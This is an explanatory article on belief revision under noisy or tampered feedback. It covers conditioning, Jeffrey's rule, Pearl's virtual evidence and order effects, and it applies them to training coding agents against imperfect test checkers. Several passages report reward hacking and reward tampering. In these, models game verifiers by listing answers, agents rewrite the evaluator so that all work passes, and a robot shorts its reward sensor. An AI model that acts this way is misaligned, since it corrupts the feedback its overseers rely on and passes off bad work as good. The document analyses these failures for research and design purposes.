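# Learning from feedback that may be noisy or tampered with

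## How feedback can be wrong, and how beliefs are revised

An agent learns from feedback when it changes its beliefs or behaviour in response to signals about the world or its own performance. A signal may be a reward, a label on an example or a sensor reading. It reaches the learner through a channel, the whole path by which a fact becomes the number or word the learner receives, and something can go wrong anywhere along that path. How far a learner should believe such signals is an old problem in probability theory and the philosophy of evidence, and it is now a practical problem in machine learning because developers train language models against automatic checkers that make mistakes.

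A coding agent's developers might give it a bug to fix, run tests on the fix, and reward it with one point if every test passes. The test results are the agent's only evidence of whether the fix was good, and bad fixes sometimes pass. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an audit of a benchmark called SWE-Bench Pro, found tasks whose tests cover so little of the requested feature that an incomplete fix can pass. Counting faults of every kind, OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken. Human reviewers are often stricter than tests. For *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, had four software maintainers review 296 AI-written fixes for a related benchmark, SWE-bench Verified. The maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the fixes that passed the tests, even after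 METR allowed for the maintainers' own inconsistency.

### Credence, conditioning and odds

A credence is an agent's degree of belief in a proposition, expressed as a probability between 0 and 1. An agent's prior is its credence before it receives a given piece of evidence. The standard rule for revising a prior is conditioning. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* describes it, the agent drops to zero its credence in every possibility that the evidence rules out, then multiplies the remaining credences by a common factor so that they sum to 1. The remaining possibilities keep their ratios, so if one was twice as probable as another before, it still is. The evidence itself ends up with probability 1, which means the agent treats it as certain once learned.

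Suppose now that half of the coding agent's work is good. Suppose too that the checker is honest, in the sense that nobody has interfered with it, and that it passes 90% of good work and 20% of bad work. Its false-positive rate, the share of bad results it accepts, is then 20%, and its false-negative rate, the share of good results it rejects, is 10%. A hundred pieces of work would on average divide like this:

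| | Pass | Fail | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good work | 45 | 5 | 50 |
| Bad work | 10 | 40 | 50 |
| Total | 55 | 45 | 100 |

When a piece of work passes, the agent can strike out the "Fail" column. Of the 55 pieces that remain, 45 are good, so its credence that this one is good should rise from 0.5 to 45/55, or about 0.818. Bayes' theorem gives the same answer without the table:

$$P(\text{good} \mid \text{pass}) = \frac{0.5 \times 0.9}{0.5 \times 0.9 + 0.5 \times 0.2} = \frac{0.9}{1.1} \approx 0.818$$

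The expression on the left is the conditional probability that the work is good, given that it passed. Doctors do this calculation when they interpret a screening test of known accuracy, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayes' Theorem* (2003) uses that example to introduce this form of the theorem. After a fail, the agent's credence that the work is good should drop to 5/45, about 0.111.

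Odds make the arithmetic shorter. The odds of a proposition are its probability divided by the probability that it is false, so a credence of 0.5 corresponds to odds of 1. The likelihood ratio is the probability of the evidence if the proposition is true divided by its probability if the proposition is false. For a pass, that is 0.9/0.2, or 4.5. Conditioning multiplies the old odds by the likelihood ratio, so the new odds are 4.5, which is a probability of 4.5/5.5, or 0.818 again. The ratio of new odds to old odds is the Bayes factor, and it measures what the evidence contributed apart from the prior. If only one piece of work in ten were good, a pass would still have a Bayes factor of 4.5, but it would raise the agent's credence from 0.1 to only 0.333.

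A second pass from another checker with the same error rates would multiply the odds by 4.5 again and raise the credence to about 0.953, provided the two checkers err independently. If the second pass comes from rerunning the same tests, and those tests always give the same result, it adds no evidence.

### How labels and rewards enter training

In supervised learning, a model learns from labelled examples to predict the label of each example. A loss function scores each prediction. The usual loss for classification is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the recorded label, and training adjusts the model's parameters to reduce the average loss. This calculation treats wrong labels the same as right ones. If the labels were the honest checker's verdicts and the model couldn't tell good work from bad, it would minimize its average loss by predicting "pass" with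 probability 0.55, the share of work that passes, even though only half of the work is good. Wrong labels are common in real data. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, reports that about 20% of the labels are wrong in PRM800K, a dataset of judgements on individual steps of mathematical reasoning.

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns from numerical rewards instead of being shown the right answers. It chooses actions using a policy, a rule that gives each possible action a probability, and training makes well-rewarded actions more probable. A common version for language models is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which the model writes several answers to one question and a program gives each a 1 if it passes or a 0 if it fails. GRPO, a widely used algorithm, then subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward and divides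 the result by the group's standard deviation. If two of four answers pass, the average and the standard deviation are both 0.5, so each pass counts as +1 and each fail as −1. If one of the passing answers is bad, it still counts as +1, and the update pushes the model towards it as strongly as towards the good one.

Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, distinguish the true reward, which is what the designers want to reward, from the observed reward, which is the number the learner receives. Training uses only the observed reward. In the example above, ten of every 55 passes are errors, and the learner cannot tell which ten from the rewards. More generally, Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) prove in *Verifier Errors in RLVR* that without another source of information about correctness, even a complete record of training is not enough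 to identify which accepted answers are wrong.

GRPO does not compute a credence of 0.818, or any other credence, at any step, so a theory of rational belief bears on such training indirectly. The theory may guide the designers, who have to decide how much a pass should count before they use it in an update. It may also describe a different sort of agent that has explicit beliefs about its own feedback channel and acts on them.

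### Four kinds of failure

**Random error.** *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) defines an error as random if it is independent of the question and the answer once the answer's true quality is fixed. The error rates then stay constant whatever the learner does. Human reviewers come fairly close to this. METR showed project maintainers human-written patches that the projects had already merged, without revealing where any patch came from, and the maintainers accepted only 68% of them. Some of the rejections surely reflect taste, which isn't random, but METR treats the shortfall as noise and scales its results by it.

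One SWE-bench Verified task asks for a change to a Python tool, and its tests import a function called `get_annotation`, which the task description never mentions. A programmer who solves the problem but gives the function another name will fail on every attempt. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives this example from an audit of 138 problems, 35.5% of which had tests that required such details. (OpenAI had picked problems that one of its models often failed, so the share for the whole benchmark is probably lower.) Rerunning the tests does not help, because each run repeats the same error.

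In *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026) studied a task in which a model has to infer a general rule from examples, such as "trains carrying red cars go east". The checker confirms only that the output assigns each train its correct direction. Models trained with verifiable rewards stopped looking for rules and listed each train's direction, which the checker accepts. Gupta and Joshi call a mistaken pass exploitable when the policy can trigger it often enough for training to reinforce the behaviour. This flaw may be as permanent as the demand for `get_annotation`, but the harm it does depends on the learner, because a policy too weak to trigger the mistaken pass cannot exploit it.

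With this kind of failure, the honest checker's 20% rate of passing bad work applies only to the sort of bad work on which it was measured. Suppose half of the agent's output is still good, but its bad work drifts towards a kind that always passes. The likelihood ratio of a pass then falls from 4.5 to 0.9, and the right credence that the work is good after a pass is about 0.474. That is slightly below the prior of 0.5, so a pass is now weak evidence that the work is bad.

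Reward tampering means gaining observed reward by influencing the process that produces it, instead of doing the task. Everitt and colleagues imagine an intelligent agent that hijacks its reward channel and gives itself the maximum. In a more ordinary case, found in several of the experiments that Gupta and Joshi survey, a coding agent has permission to overwrite the program that evaluates it. If the agent rewrites that program so that everything passes, it receives the reward every time, but good and bad work pass equally often. The likelihood ratio is then 1, and a pass should leave the agent's credence at 0.5.

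Helff and colleagues distinguish overt manipulation from exploiting what a checker fails to enforce, which is roughly the distinction between tampering and a triggerable error. Some cases are hard to classify this way. In another example from Everitt and colleagues, a household robot finds that its reward sensor short-circuits under the shower and then gives the highest possible reading. The robot has physically altered the feedback channel, as in tampering, but it only had to learn where to stand, as with a triggerable error. Everitt and colleagues call all these cases reward corruption and give them a single formal model, because in each the observed reward may be a biased estimate of the true one.

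Philosophers call experience "uncertain evidence" when it makes a proposition more or less probable without settling it, such as a glimpse of something in poor light. Conditioning, the standard picture of belief revision, leaves no room for doubts about the evidence, as the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz notes in a blog post. Random error fits the term well. A persistent fault also fits if the learner is unsure only whether the fault exists, because the doubt then concerns a fixed fact about the checker. The term does not fully cover tampering or errors that the learner can trigger, because the learner's actions then change how the signal relates to the fact.

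The term is also ambiguous. When the coding agent receives a 1, it can be certain that a 1 arrived but still doubt whether the work is good. One can describe this as uncertain evidence that the work is good or as certain evidence that the checker returned a pass, and the choice between these descriptions matters a good deal.

### Five views and where they part

On one view, which goes back to the philosopher Richard Jeffrey, a signal sets a new probability. After the pass, the agent's credence that the work is good becomes some figure, such as 0.8, and the agent adjusts its other beliefs to fit (a "Jeffrey shift"). On a second view, which the computer scientist Judea Pearl put into practical form, a signal carries a fixed weight of evidence, so a pass multiplies the odds that the work is good by 4.5, whatever they were before. A third view is that the agent should condition on the certain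 fact that the checker returned a pass, and put all its doubt into a model of how checkers come to return passes. A more statistical approach, used in *Noise-corrected GRPO*, is to estimate how often the checker flips a reward and correct the training update to match. The last view is that no treatment of the signal is enough while the learner can influence it, so designers should collect feedback where the learner's actions cannot corrupt it.

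These views differ on whether the order of evidence matters. Suppose the work passes one checker and fails another, with the same error rates and independent errors. If each verdict multiplies the odds, they become 4.5 times 1/8, which gives a credence of 0.36 in either order. If each verdict sets the credence outright, only the last one counts, and the agent ends at 0.818 if the pass came second or 0.111 if the fail did.

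They also disagree about how to handle discredited sources. An agent that has moved from 0.5 to 0.818 may learn a week later that the checker had been passing everything that day. Presumably it should go back to 0.5, but if it stored only the new number, it may be unable to work out what to undo.

Errors that depend on behaviour are a problem for any method that relies on error rates measured in advance, and researchers who study training disagree about how serious the problem is. *Wrong the Same Way* (2026) describes two accounts in the literature. In the first, training is robust to false positives, and a model that games its checker had that tendency before the training began. In the second, training amplifies the gaming.

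An agent can have accurate beliefs and still have an incentive to tamper. The agent that rewrote its evaluator can know that a pass is now worthless as evidence and that its work is as likely to be bad as good. If it pursues the observed reward, that knowledge gives it no reason to stop. The question that matters most to the five views is whether a better account of belief could give it a reason, or whether the remedy has to be a change in what the agent pursues or in what it can modify.

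## The view that a signal sets a new probability

Conditioning requires a proposition that the agent has become certain of, and Richard Jeffrey thought that experience often doesn't provide one. Suppose a listener is about to hear a recording of Shakespeare. She knows that the reader is either Laurence Olivier or John Gielgud and gives each about an even chance. When she hears the voice, her credence in Gielgud rises to 0.9. In *Bayesianism with a Human Face*, Jeffrey grants that definite features of the sound justified the change. But the listener can't describe those features in any sentence that she now fully believes, and she wouldn't recognise such a sentence if someone else wrote it down. People recognise faces, handwriting and food in much the same way.

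*Radical Probabilism* (2020), by the AI researcher Abram Demski, presents a dialogue about whether the listener must be certain of something, if only of her own experience. Each time the defender of conditioning proposes a certainty, an imagined Jeffrey answers that it is either uncertain after all or too uninformative to explain her change in belief. She may be certain that she had an experience, for example, but that gives her no reason to favour Gielgud. In the book chapter *Decision*, Jeffrey himself recalls meeting New York's Mayor Dinkins on Broadway. The police, cameramen and campaign badges left him in no doubt about who it was, but any statement he could have conditioned on was uncertain, because the people in uniform might have been actors.

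This case is weaker for a coding agent whose checker returns a 1, because the agent can describe its evidence with the sort of sentence Jeffrey says we lack, "the checker returned a pass". It is stronger for an agent that judges its work from a screenshot. A neural network may turn the image into a probability of 0.8 that the page displays correctly, and the numbers inside the network need not correspond to any statement the agent could believe or doubt.

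### Deriving the rule

Write *p* for the agent's old credences and *q* for its new ones. Whatever the agent has learned, the law of total probability requires that for any proposition *H*,

$$q(H) = q(H \mid \text{good})\,q(\text{good}) + q(H \mid \text{bad})\,q(\text{bad})$$

Jeffrey adds one assumption, rigidity: the signal changes how probable it is that the work is good, but not how probable *H* is given that the work is good, or given that it is bad. The old conditional probabilities can then replace the new ones:

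$$q(H) = p(H \mid \text{good})\,q(\text{good}) + p(H \mid \text{bad})\,q(\text{bad})$$

This is Jeffrey's rule for two cells. Suppose the agent thinks a maintainer would merge good work with probability 0.7 and bad work with probability 0.1. Before the check, when half the work is good, its credence that a maintainer would merge this piece is 0.4. If a pass moves its credence in "good" to 0.8, its credence in a merge rises to 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.58.

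The same reasoning works for any partition, which is a set of propositions of which exactly one is true. If experience gives the cells $E_1, \dots, E_n$ new probabilities and rigidity holds for each, then

$$q(H) = \sum_i p(H \mid E_i)\,q(E_i)$$

Weisberg, in *Varieties of Bayesianism*, illustrates this with Jeffrey's best-known example, in which you see a sock by dim candlelight and wonder whether it is yours or your roommate's. It looks red but might be green or blue. Suppose the glimpse justifies credences of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 in the three colours, and your earlier credence that the sock was yours was 0.5 if red, 0.1 if green and 0.2 if blue. The glimpse gave you information only about the colour, not about who owns socks of which colour, so those conditional credences stay the same. Your new credence that the sock is yours should therefore be 0.35 + 0.02 + 0.02, or 0.39.

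Ordinary conditioning is the special case in which one cell, *E*, receives probability 1. The other terms vanish, leaving $q(H) = p(H \mid E)$. Jeffrey stresses that certainty about *E* justifies this result only if the probabilities conditional on *E* stay the same, a condition called rigidity.

If the agent's credence in "good" is already 0.8, a second instruction to set it to 0.8 leaves every term in the formula unchanged. This is appropriate for a rerun of the same tests, but a pass from a second, independent checker should raise the credence further, and the agent would have to supply the new figure itself. The order of conflicting signals can also matter, because each new probability replaces the last.

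### When conditional probabilities should stay fixed

Rigidity is reasonable when a signal bears on other questions only through the cells of the partition. Jeffrey asks, for example, how probable it is that the reader on the record, whoever he is, loved Vivien Leigh, Olivier's wife for twenty years. Hearing the voice gives the listener no evidence about either actor's feelings. The listener's credence that the reader loved Leigh should fall, but only because the reader is now less likely to be Olivier.

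Symmetry can justify rigidity as well. Diaconis and Zabell (1982), in *Updating Subjective Probability*, consider three trials that each come out 0 or 1. The agent regards their order as irrelevant. Suppose the trials are three bug fixes and the agent becomes more confident that exactly one of them works. If it still regards the fixes as interchangeable, then given that exactly one works, each has a one-third chance of being that one, just as before.

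Jeffrey compares rigidity to the engineer's assumption that the rods in a machine do not bend, which holds only within load limits. Rigidity soon fails for the coding agent. Before the check, its credence in a pass was 0.9 if the work was good and 0.2 if it was bad. If it now moves its credence in "good" to 0.8 and keeps those conditional probabilities, its credence that the checker returned a pass is 0.76, although it has just seen the pass. The shift still gives a sensible answer about merging, because the verdict affects that only through the quality of the work. An agent that can represent the verdict as a proposition needs finer cells that distinguish a pass from a fail, or it can condition on the verdict.

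Other signals do not supply new probabilities for a partition. Weisberg discusses a case by Bas van Fraassen in which a soldier, Judy Benjamin, is lost in a field of four equal quadrants. Her base radios that if she is in the north, the odds are 3 to 1 that she is in the east. This changes the conditional probability of east given north, which a shift between north and south must leave alone. Weisberg suspects that the difficulty comes from describing what she learned too simply. She could condition on the fact that the base sent the message and decide how far to trust it.

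### The betting argument

Philosophers often defend rules for credence with a Dutch book, a set of bets that an agent regards as fair but that together lose money however things turn out. Armendt, in *Is There a Dutch Book Argument for Probability Kinematics?* (1980), builds one against agents who break rigidity. ("Probability kinematics" is Jeffrey's name for his rule.)

Suppose the agent's credence that a maintainer will merge the work, given that the work is good, is 0.7, and its rule for revising beliefs will lower this to 0.5 after the check, whatever the verdict. Before the check, a bookmaker sells the agent a ticket for $0.70 that pays $1 if the work is good and gets merged, and refunds its price if the work is bad. After the check, the agent considers $0.50 a fair price for a ticket on the same terms, so the bookmaker buys one from it. If the work is good, the payouts cancel and the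 bookmaker gains $0.20. If the work is bad, both sides get their money back.

To profit either way, the bookmaker also sells the agent a side bet before the check. It costs $0.05 and pays $0.10 if the work is good, which is fair at a credence of 0.5. The agent now loses $0.15 if the work is good and $0.05 if it is bad.

The scheme works only if the bookmaker knows in advance that the conditional credence will fall. If it were going to rise, he would need to buy first and sell later. Armendt therefore assumes that the agent and the bookmaker both know the agent's rule for changing its beliefs and which propositions the experience will affect directly.

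For rules under which the direction depends on the agent's new credence in "good", Armendt adds an independence condition. Given that the work is good, learning how confident the agent will become must not change the probability of *H*. This is often plausible. If a coin is fair, the chance of heads on the next toss is one half, whatever the agent will think of the coin by then. The condition fails when *H* depends on the agent's beliefs, as many propositions will if the agent acts on its beliefs. For example, if the agent submits its work whenever its credence in "good" reaches 0.75, then whether it submits depends on that credence even when the quality is fixed. Armendt concludes that breaking rigidity for propositions of this kind need not expose the agent to a Dutch book.

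Jeffrey himself did not think that rational updates had to be rigid. As Richard Bradley explains in *Radical probabilism and Bayesian conditioning* (2005), Jeffrey's "radical probabilism" denied both that learning has an ideal, unbiased starting point and that only new certainties can justify a change of belief. Demski connects this to the betting argument. A Dutch book is supposed to show that an agent is incoherent, so the bookmaker must not know anything that the agent doesn't. If the bookmaker can predict the agent's update but the agent can't, the bookmaker's profit shows only that he was better informed. On Demski's reading, the argument therefore establishes only that an agent should update rigidly if it knows how it will update.

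Demski argues that a computer program may not know in advance how it will update, even though its update rule is a formula, because it cannot always anticipate the result of a computation before running it. An agent that thinks for longer about a mathematical question may revise its conditional credences in ways it could not have planned. It should still not expect its credence to move in a particular direction, and its credences must eventually settle down. Demski says that without this motivation from computation, it would be hard to take much interest in the view that a signal sets a new probability.

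### How little the rule excludes

Even without giving up rigidity, Jeffrey's rule permits nearly any change of belief. Suppose that the work is either good or bad and that the checker is either intact or altered. This gives four possible worlds: good and intact, good and altered, bad and intact, bad and altered. Let each world be its own cell. Within a single world every proposition is simply true or false, so its probability conditional on that world is 1 or 0 both before and after the update. Rigidity holds automatically, and the formula reduces to

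$$q(H) = \sum_{w \in H} q(w)$$

where the sum runs over the worlds in which *H* is true. The agent can enter any four probabilities that sum to 1 and get the same four back. With finitely many worlds, the only changes that this excludes are those that raise the probability of a world from zero, because the old probabilities conditional on such a world are undefined. Jeffrey saw this clearly and remarked that using such a fine partition amounts to starting over from scratch. The rule does useful work only when the cells are coarser than the beliefs that the agent wants to revise.

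Even with coarse cells, the rule doesn't specify whether a pass should move the credence in "good" to 0.6, 0.8 or 0.99. Philosophers call this the input problem. Weisberg considers the rule "nearly vacuous" without constraints on its inputs, though he notes that conditioning has a similar gap, since it has no test for when a proposition counts as new evidence.

The gap is a problem for the coding agent. To calculate the figure of 0.818, the agent must use the prior, the error rates and the fact that the checker returned a pass, so it has already conditioned on the pass. The Jeffrey shift then only updates its other beliefs to match. If the agent can't do that calculation, it needs another source for the number, and no single number suits every pass because the right one depends on the prior. An agent that always moved to 0.8 after a pass would be badly overconfident whenever good work was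 rare.

Weisberg describes Hartry Field's attempt to supply the missing rule for assigning inputs to experiences. Daniel Garber showed that under Field's rule, repeating the same experience could raise a hypothesis's probability without limit. Jeffrey's critics have also asked how he could regard probabilities as subjective and still call some judgements better than others. Lyle Zynda argues in *Radical Probabilism Revisited* that Jeffrey could consistently do both, but this consistency would not help a designer choose which number to enter.

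A track record is probably the best practical answer. If the listener has often been 90% confident about who was reading and was right nine times in ten, that is a good reason to accept her next 90% estimate, even if nobody can describe what she hears. Demski treats this match between confidence and frequency, called calibration, as a requirement of rationality, arguing that a bookmaker could profit in the long run from an agent whose "80%" events happen 90% of the time. But a good record supports new inputs only under similar conditions. A checker's record on ordinary mistakes is a poor guide once the agent has learned to produce the mistakes that the checker misses.

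### Relatives in machine learning

Soft labels are a close practical relative of Jeffrey's inputs. Instead of recording an example as simply "good", a designer can label it good with probability 0.8 and bad with probability 0.2. If the model predicts "good" with probability *r*, its loss is

$$-0.8\log r - 0.2\log(1-r)$$

which is smallest when *r* is 0.8. Once the model predicts 0.8, another copy of the label exerts no pull on it, just as a repeated shift has no effect. The likeness is imperfect, because a training step usually moves the prediction only part of the way and may also disturb conditional predictions that rigidity would have kept fixed.

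Jeffrey's rule is also linked to expectation maximisation, a standard method for fitting models that contain hidden facts. Jacobs (2024), in *Getting Wiser from Multiple Data*, writes the rule as an average of Bayesian updates, one for each piece of evidence. Suppose the honest checker passes 70 out of 100 pieces of work, although the agent expected 55. The hidden fact is whether each piece is good, which has probability 0.818 after a pass and 0.111 after a fail. Averaging over the 70 passes and 30 fails gives a new estimate of 0.606 for the share of good work.

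For this problem, that average is exactly one step of expectation maximisation. The next step takes 0.606 as the prior, keeps the checker's error rates fixed, and recalculates the probability that work is good given a pass and given a fail. This raises the estimate to 0.660, and further steps bring it closer to 0.714, the share of good work at which one would expect 70 passes. Repeating the Jeffrey shift would leave the estimate at 0.606, because it holds fixed the probability that work is good given a pass, whereas expectation maximisation holds fixed the probability of a pass given good work.

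Averaging suits results from many different pieces of work, not several verdicts on the same piece. Specialists do not find this distinction obvious. Jacobs sent about a hundred colleagues a question about updating the probability of a disease after two positive tests and one negative, and left them to decide whether all three tests were on the same person. Seventeen replied, and none used the Jeffrey average.

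### What tampering does to the input

After a Jeffrey shift, the credence in each cell equals the input for that cell, regardless of the earlier credence. Suppose the agent gives its work a 1% chance of being good and then receives an input of 0.99. Its credence in "good" becomes 0.99, and its credence that a maintainer would merge the work rises from 0.106 to 0.694. If it had instead conditioned on a pass from the honest checker, its credence in "good" would have risen to only 0.043. Neither a sceptical prior nor a long run of honest signals protects against a false input, because the latest input replaces their effect on the credence. If designers feed a channel's output straight into the rule, anyone who controls the channel, possibly the agent itself, can set the agent's credence.

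An agent can at least reverse the damage as long as the inputs stay strictly between 0 and 1. If its credence in "the work is good" has shifted to 0.99, it can return to 0.5 when it gets a better input, whereas conditioning on that claim would make it certain, and no later conditioning could lower its credence.

Jeffrey would presumably have objected to feeding a channel's output into his rule. On his account, the input is the agent's own judgement after an experience, so an agent that suspected tampering could respond to a pass with a probability of 0.5, as a sensible person would. But the agent then resists tampering because of whatever makes it choose 0.5 over 0.99, which must include some opinion about whether anyone has interfered with the checker. Jeffrey's rule takes the result of that reasoning as given, so a designer who wants an agent to resist tampering has to build the reasoning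 separately.

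## The view that a signal adds a fixed weight of evidence, and the dispute over order

A Jeffrey shift overwrites the old probabilities of its cells, so when two signals conflict about one proposition, the later one wins. Order can also matter when the signals agree and concern different propositions. Suppose the coding agent has changed two pages of a website. Let A be the proposition that the first page now displays correctly, and B the proposition that the second one does. The pages share a stylesheet, so they tend to work or break together, and the agent starts with these credences:

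| | B true | B false |
|---|---|---|
| A true | 30% | 20% |
| A false | 20% | 30% |

The agent glances at a blurry screenshot of each page, and each glance leaves it 60% confident that the page is right. Suppose it looks at the second page first. Raising B from 50% to 60% multiplies the two cells where B is true by 1.2 and the other two by 0.8. The top row becomes 36% and 16%, and the bottom row becomes 24% and 24%. This raises A to 52% before the agent has looked at the first page. When it does look, it raises A to 60%, which also raises B to 61.5% because the pages are related. In the reverse order, B ends at 60% and A at 61.5%.

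Now suppose that each glance multiplies the odds of its proposition by 3:2 instead of setting a probability. The agent multiplies a cell by 3 for each page that is right in that cell and by 2 for each page that is wrong. The four cells go from 30, 20, 20 and 30 to 270, 120, 120 and 120, and the agent divides by the total of 630 to get probabilities. The result is the same whichever glance comes first.

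| | Start | Set B, then A | Set A, then B | Two 3:2 factors, either order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both pages right | 30% | 41.5% | 41.5% | 42.9% |
| Only the first right | 20% | 18.5% | 20.0% | 19.0% |
| Only the second right | 20% | 20.0% | 18.5% | 19.0% |
| Neither right | 30% | 20.0% | 20.0% | 19.0% |
| Credence in A | 50% | 60.0% | 61.5% | 61.9% |
| Credence in B | 50% | 61.5% | 60.0% | 61.9% |

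Demski gives this example in *Radical Probabilism*, but his post writes the factors as P(B | E), where E is the evidence from the glance. They should be P(E | B), the probability of the evidence if the page is right. P(B | E) is the agent's credence after the glance, which already includes the agent's prior.

### Virtual evidence and Field's number

Judea Pearl's method of virtual evidence turns this multiplication into ordinary conditioning. The designer adds a proposition E to the agent's model, connects it only to B, and makes it 3/2 times as probable if B is true as if B is false. The agent then conditions on E as though it had observed it. Only the ratio matters, so likelihoods of 0.6 and 0.4 have the same effect as 0.03 and 0.02. Nobody has to say what E is, so the method works in the cases that interested Jeffrey, where a person recognises a voice but can't describe what gave it away.

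Hartry Field had proposed nearly the same arithmetic in 1978, as a theory of sensory experience. Pettigrew and Weisberg (2025), in *Jeffrey Pooling*, restate it simply. Each experience comes with a proposition *E* and a number β that measures how strongly the experience favours *E*. The agent first computes

$$q(E) = \frac{\beta\,p(E)}{\beta\,p(E) + p(\text{not-}E)}$$

and then revises its other beliefs with a Jeffrey shift. Rearranging the formula shows that β is the Bayes factor. With β at 1.5, a credence of 50% becomes 60%, and a credence of 52% becomes 61.9%. So Field kept Jeffrey's rule for spreading a change through the agent's beliefs, and added a rule for the size of the change.

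The idea that evidence has a weight separate from the prior is older. Alan Turing and I. J. Good used it in codebreaking at Bletchley Park, measuring the weight as the logarithm of the Bayes factor so that they could add weights instead of multiplying factors. In their unit, the deciban (ten times the base-10 logarithm), a pass from the honest checker has a weight of about +6.5 and a fail about −9.0, so a pass and a fail add up to about −2.5 in either order.

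### What counts as the same evidence

The mathematician Carl Wagner, in *Postscript to Richard Jeffrey's Conditioning, Kinematics, and Exchangeability*, suggests that people troubled by the order effect must hold two principles. The first, which Wagner accepts, is that an agent who learns the same things in a different order should end with the same beliefs. The second, which he calls "profoundly mistaken", is that learning the same thing means arriving at the same new probability. Rudolf Carnap had already noted the problem in letters to Jeffrey in the late 1950s. A new probability of 60% reflects everything the agent knows, including what it knew before the latest glance, so it can't measure what that glance contributed.

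The web pages illustrate Carnap's point. When the agent looks at the first page first, A goes from 50% to 60%, a Bayes factor of 1.5. When it looks at the first page second, A goes from 52% to 60%, a factor of 1.38. The two sequences therefore differed in their evidence as well as its order, and in each of them the later glance was the weaker one.

Wagner's *Probability Kinematics and Commutativity* (2002) proves this as a theorem. Suppose two agents start with the same credences *p*. One makes a Jeffrey shift on a partition with cells $E_1, E_2, \dots$ and then another on a partition with cells $F_1, F_2, \dots$. The other agent makes its shifts on the same partitions in the reverse order. If the Bayes factors for the *E* cells and those for the *F* cells are the same in both sequences, the two agents end with the same credences. Under a mild condition the converse also holds, so agents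 who end with the same credences must have used the same Bayes factors.

The proof rests on how a Jeffrey shift treats the joint cells. A shift on the *E* partition multiplies every joint cell in $E_i$ by one number, $u_i$, and a shift on the *F* partition multiplies every joint cell in $F_j$ by $v_j$. After both, the final credences *r* satisfy

$$r(E_iF_j) = \frac{u_i\,v_j\,p(E_iF_j)}{\sum_{k,l} u_k\,v_l\,p(E_kF_l)}$$

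and the product $u_i v_j$ doesn't depend on which factor came first. For the converse, hold one *F* cell fixed and compare two *E* cells:

$$\frac{u_1}{u_2} = \frac{r(E_1F_j)\,/\,r(E_2F_j)}{p(E_1F_j)\,/\,p(E_2F_j)}$$

The left side is the Bayes factor for $E_1$ against $E_2$. The right side contains only the starting and final credences, so two agents who share both must also share the Bayes factor.

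This last step needs an *F* cell that overlaps both *E* cells, since otherwise the formula divides by zero or has nothing to compare. Wagner's condition is that every pair of *E* cells has an *F* cell that overlaps both, and every pair of *F* cells has an *E* cell that overlaps both. The condition fails if the two partitions are the same. An agent could then double the odds of a proposition and later triple them, or triple them and later double them, and reach the same final odds even though the first update used a different factor in each sequence.

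Diaconis and Zabell proved a narrower result for agents who assign the same new probabilities in both orders. For these agents, the order is irrelevant exactly when each shift, made on its own, leaves the probabilities of the other partition's cells unchanged. If the two web pages were unrelated, looking at one would leave the probability for the other at 50%, and both orders would give the same table.

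Jeffrey came to favour a measure of evidence that doesn't depend on the prior, but his first choice was slightly wrong. In a 1988 paper he proposed carrying over the ratio of new to old *probabilities* from one order to the other. In the web-page example, the later glance at the first page multiplies A by 0.60/0.52 and not-A by 0.40/0.48. Applying these ratios at the start, when both stand at 50%, gives 57.7% and 41.7%, which sum to only 99.4%. Wagner found the same fault in Jeffrey's own example, where the total is 441/437. Rescaling the numbers to sum to 1 would mean that the ratios no longer match between the two orders. Ratios of new to old odds avoid this problem, because multiplying the odds by any positive factor gives valid probabilities from any prior strictly between 0 and 1. Wagner, who discussed the error with Jeffrey in the late 1990s, reports that Jeffrey found the remedy but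 never published it.

### Where the factor comes from

A designer who uses fixed factors still has to choose them. This is easy for the honest checker, because the factor can be calculated from its error rates, regardless of how much of the work is good.

Weighing a signal is harder when the signal is itself an opinion. Pettigrew and Weisberg imagine that you are 40% confident that a candidate will win an election and then read a columnist, as competent and well informed as you are, who gives the candidate an 80% chance. Averaging the two probabilities would put you at 60%. If you instead treat the columnist's odds of 4 as a Bayes factor, your odds rise from 2/3 to 8/3, which is a probability of about 73%.

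They prove that if you follow this with a Jeffrey shift, multiplying odds is the only method that guarantees the order of your reading won't matter, provided the method meets five conditions. It must depend only on the two probabilities, treat them symmetrically, combine 50% with 50% to get 50%, avoid sudden jumps, and give a higher result when one opinion is 50% and the other rises. Symmetry is the most restrictive condition. Without it, even an agent that ignores every columnist would qualify, since it ends with its original opinion in any order. Symmetry is also hard to justify for a coding agent, whose checker may be much more or much less reliable than its own hunches. A designer who distrusts a source could weaken its factor, for example by using 2 where the source's odds give 4, and order still wouldn't matter as long as the weaker factor stayed fixed.

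Pettigrew and Weisberg suggest thinking of Field's β as the odds your senses would recommend if you had no prior opinion. This is a useful test for the neural network that judges screenshots. Suppose 90% of the pages in its training data displayed correctly and its outputs match the frequencies in that data. An output of 0.8 then means the odds fell from 9 to 4, a Bayes factor of 0.44, so the screenshot is evidence that the page is *broken*. An agent that took 0.8 to mean a factor of 4 would become more confident that the page displayed correctly, when it should become less confident. To get the right factor, the designer has to divide the network's odds by the odds in its training data.

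Pettigrew and Weisberg agree that, if you can, you should condition on the fact that the columnist said 80%. They argue for a simpler rule because you may never have considered how likely a columnist is to say that, and because the full calculation can be very demanding.

### How far the two rules can differ

*The Mathematics of Changing One's Mind* (Jacobs, 2019) compares Jeffrey's rule with Pearl's on a medical test. One person in a hundred has a disease. The test comes back positive for 90% of people who have it and for 5% of people who don't. A clear positive result therefore raises the probability of disease from 1% to about 15%, and a clear negative lowers it to about 0.1%. But someone reads the result in the dark and is only 80% sure it was positive.

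Under Jeffrey's rule, the 80% is the new probability that the test was positive. The answer is a weighted average of the two clear cases:

$$0.8 \times 0.154 + 0.2 \times 0.001 \approx 0.12$$

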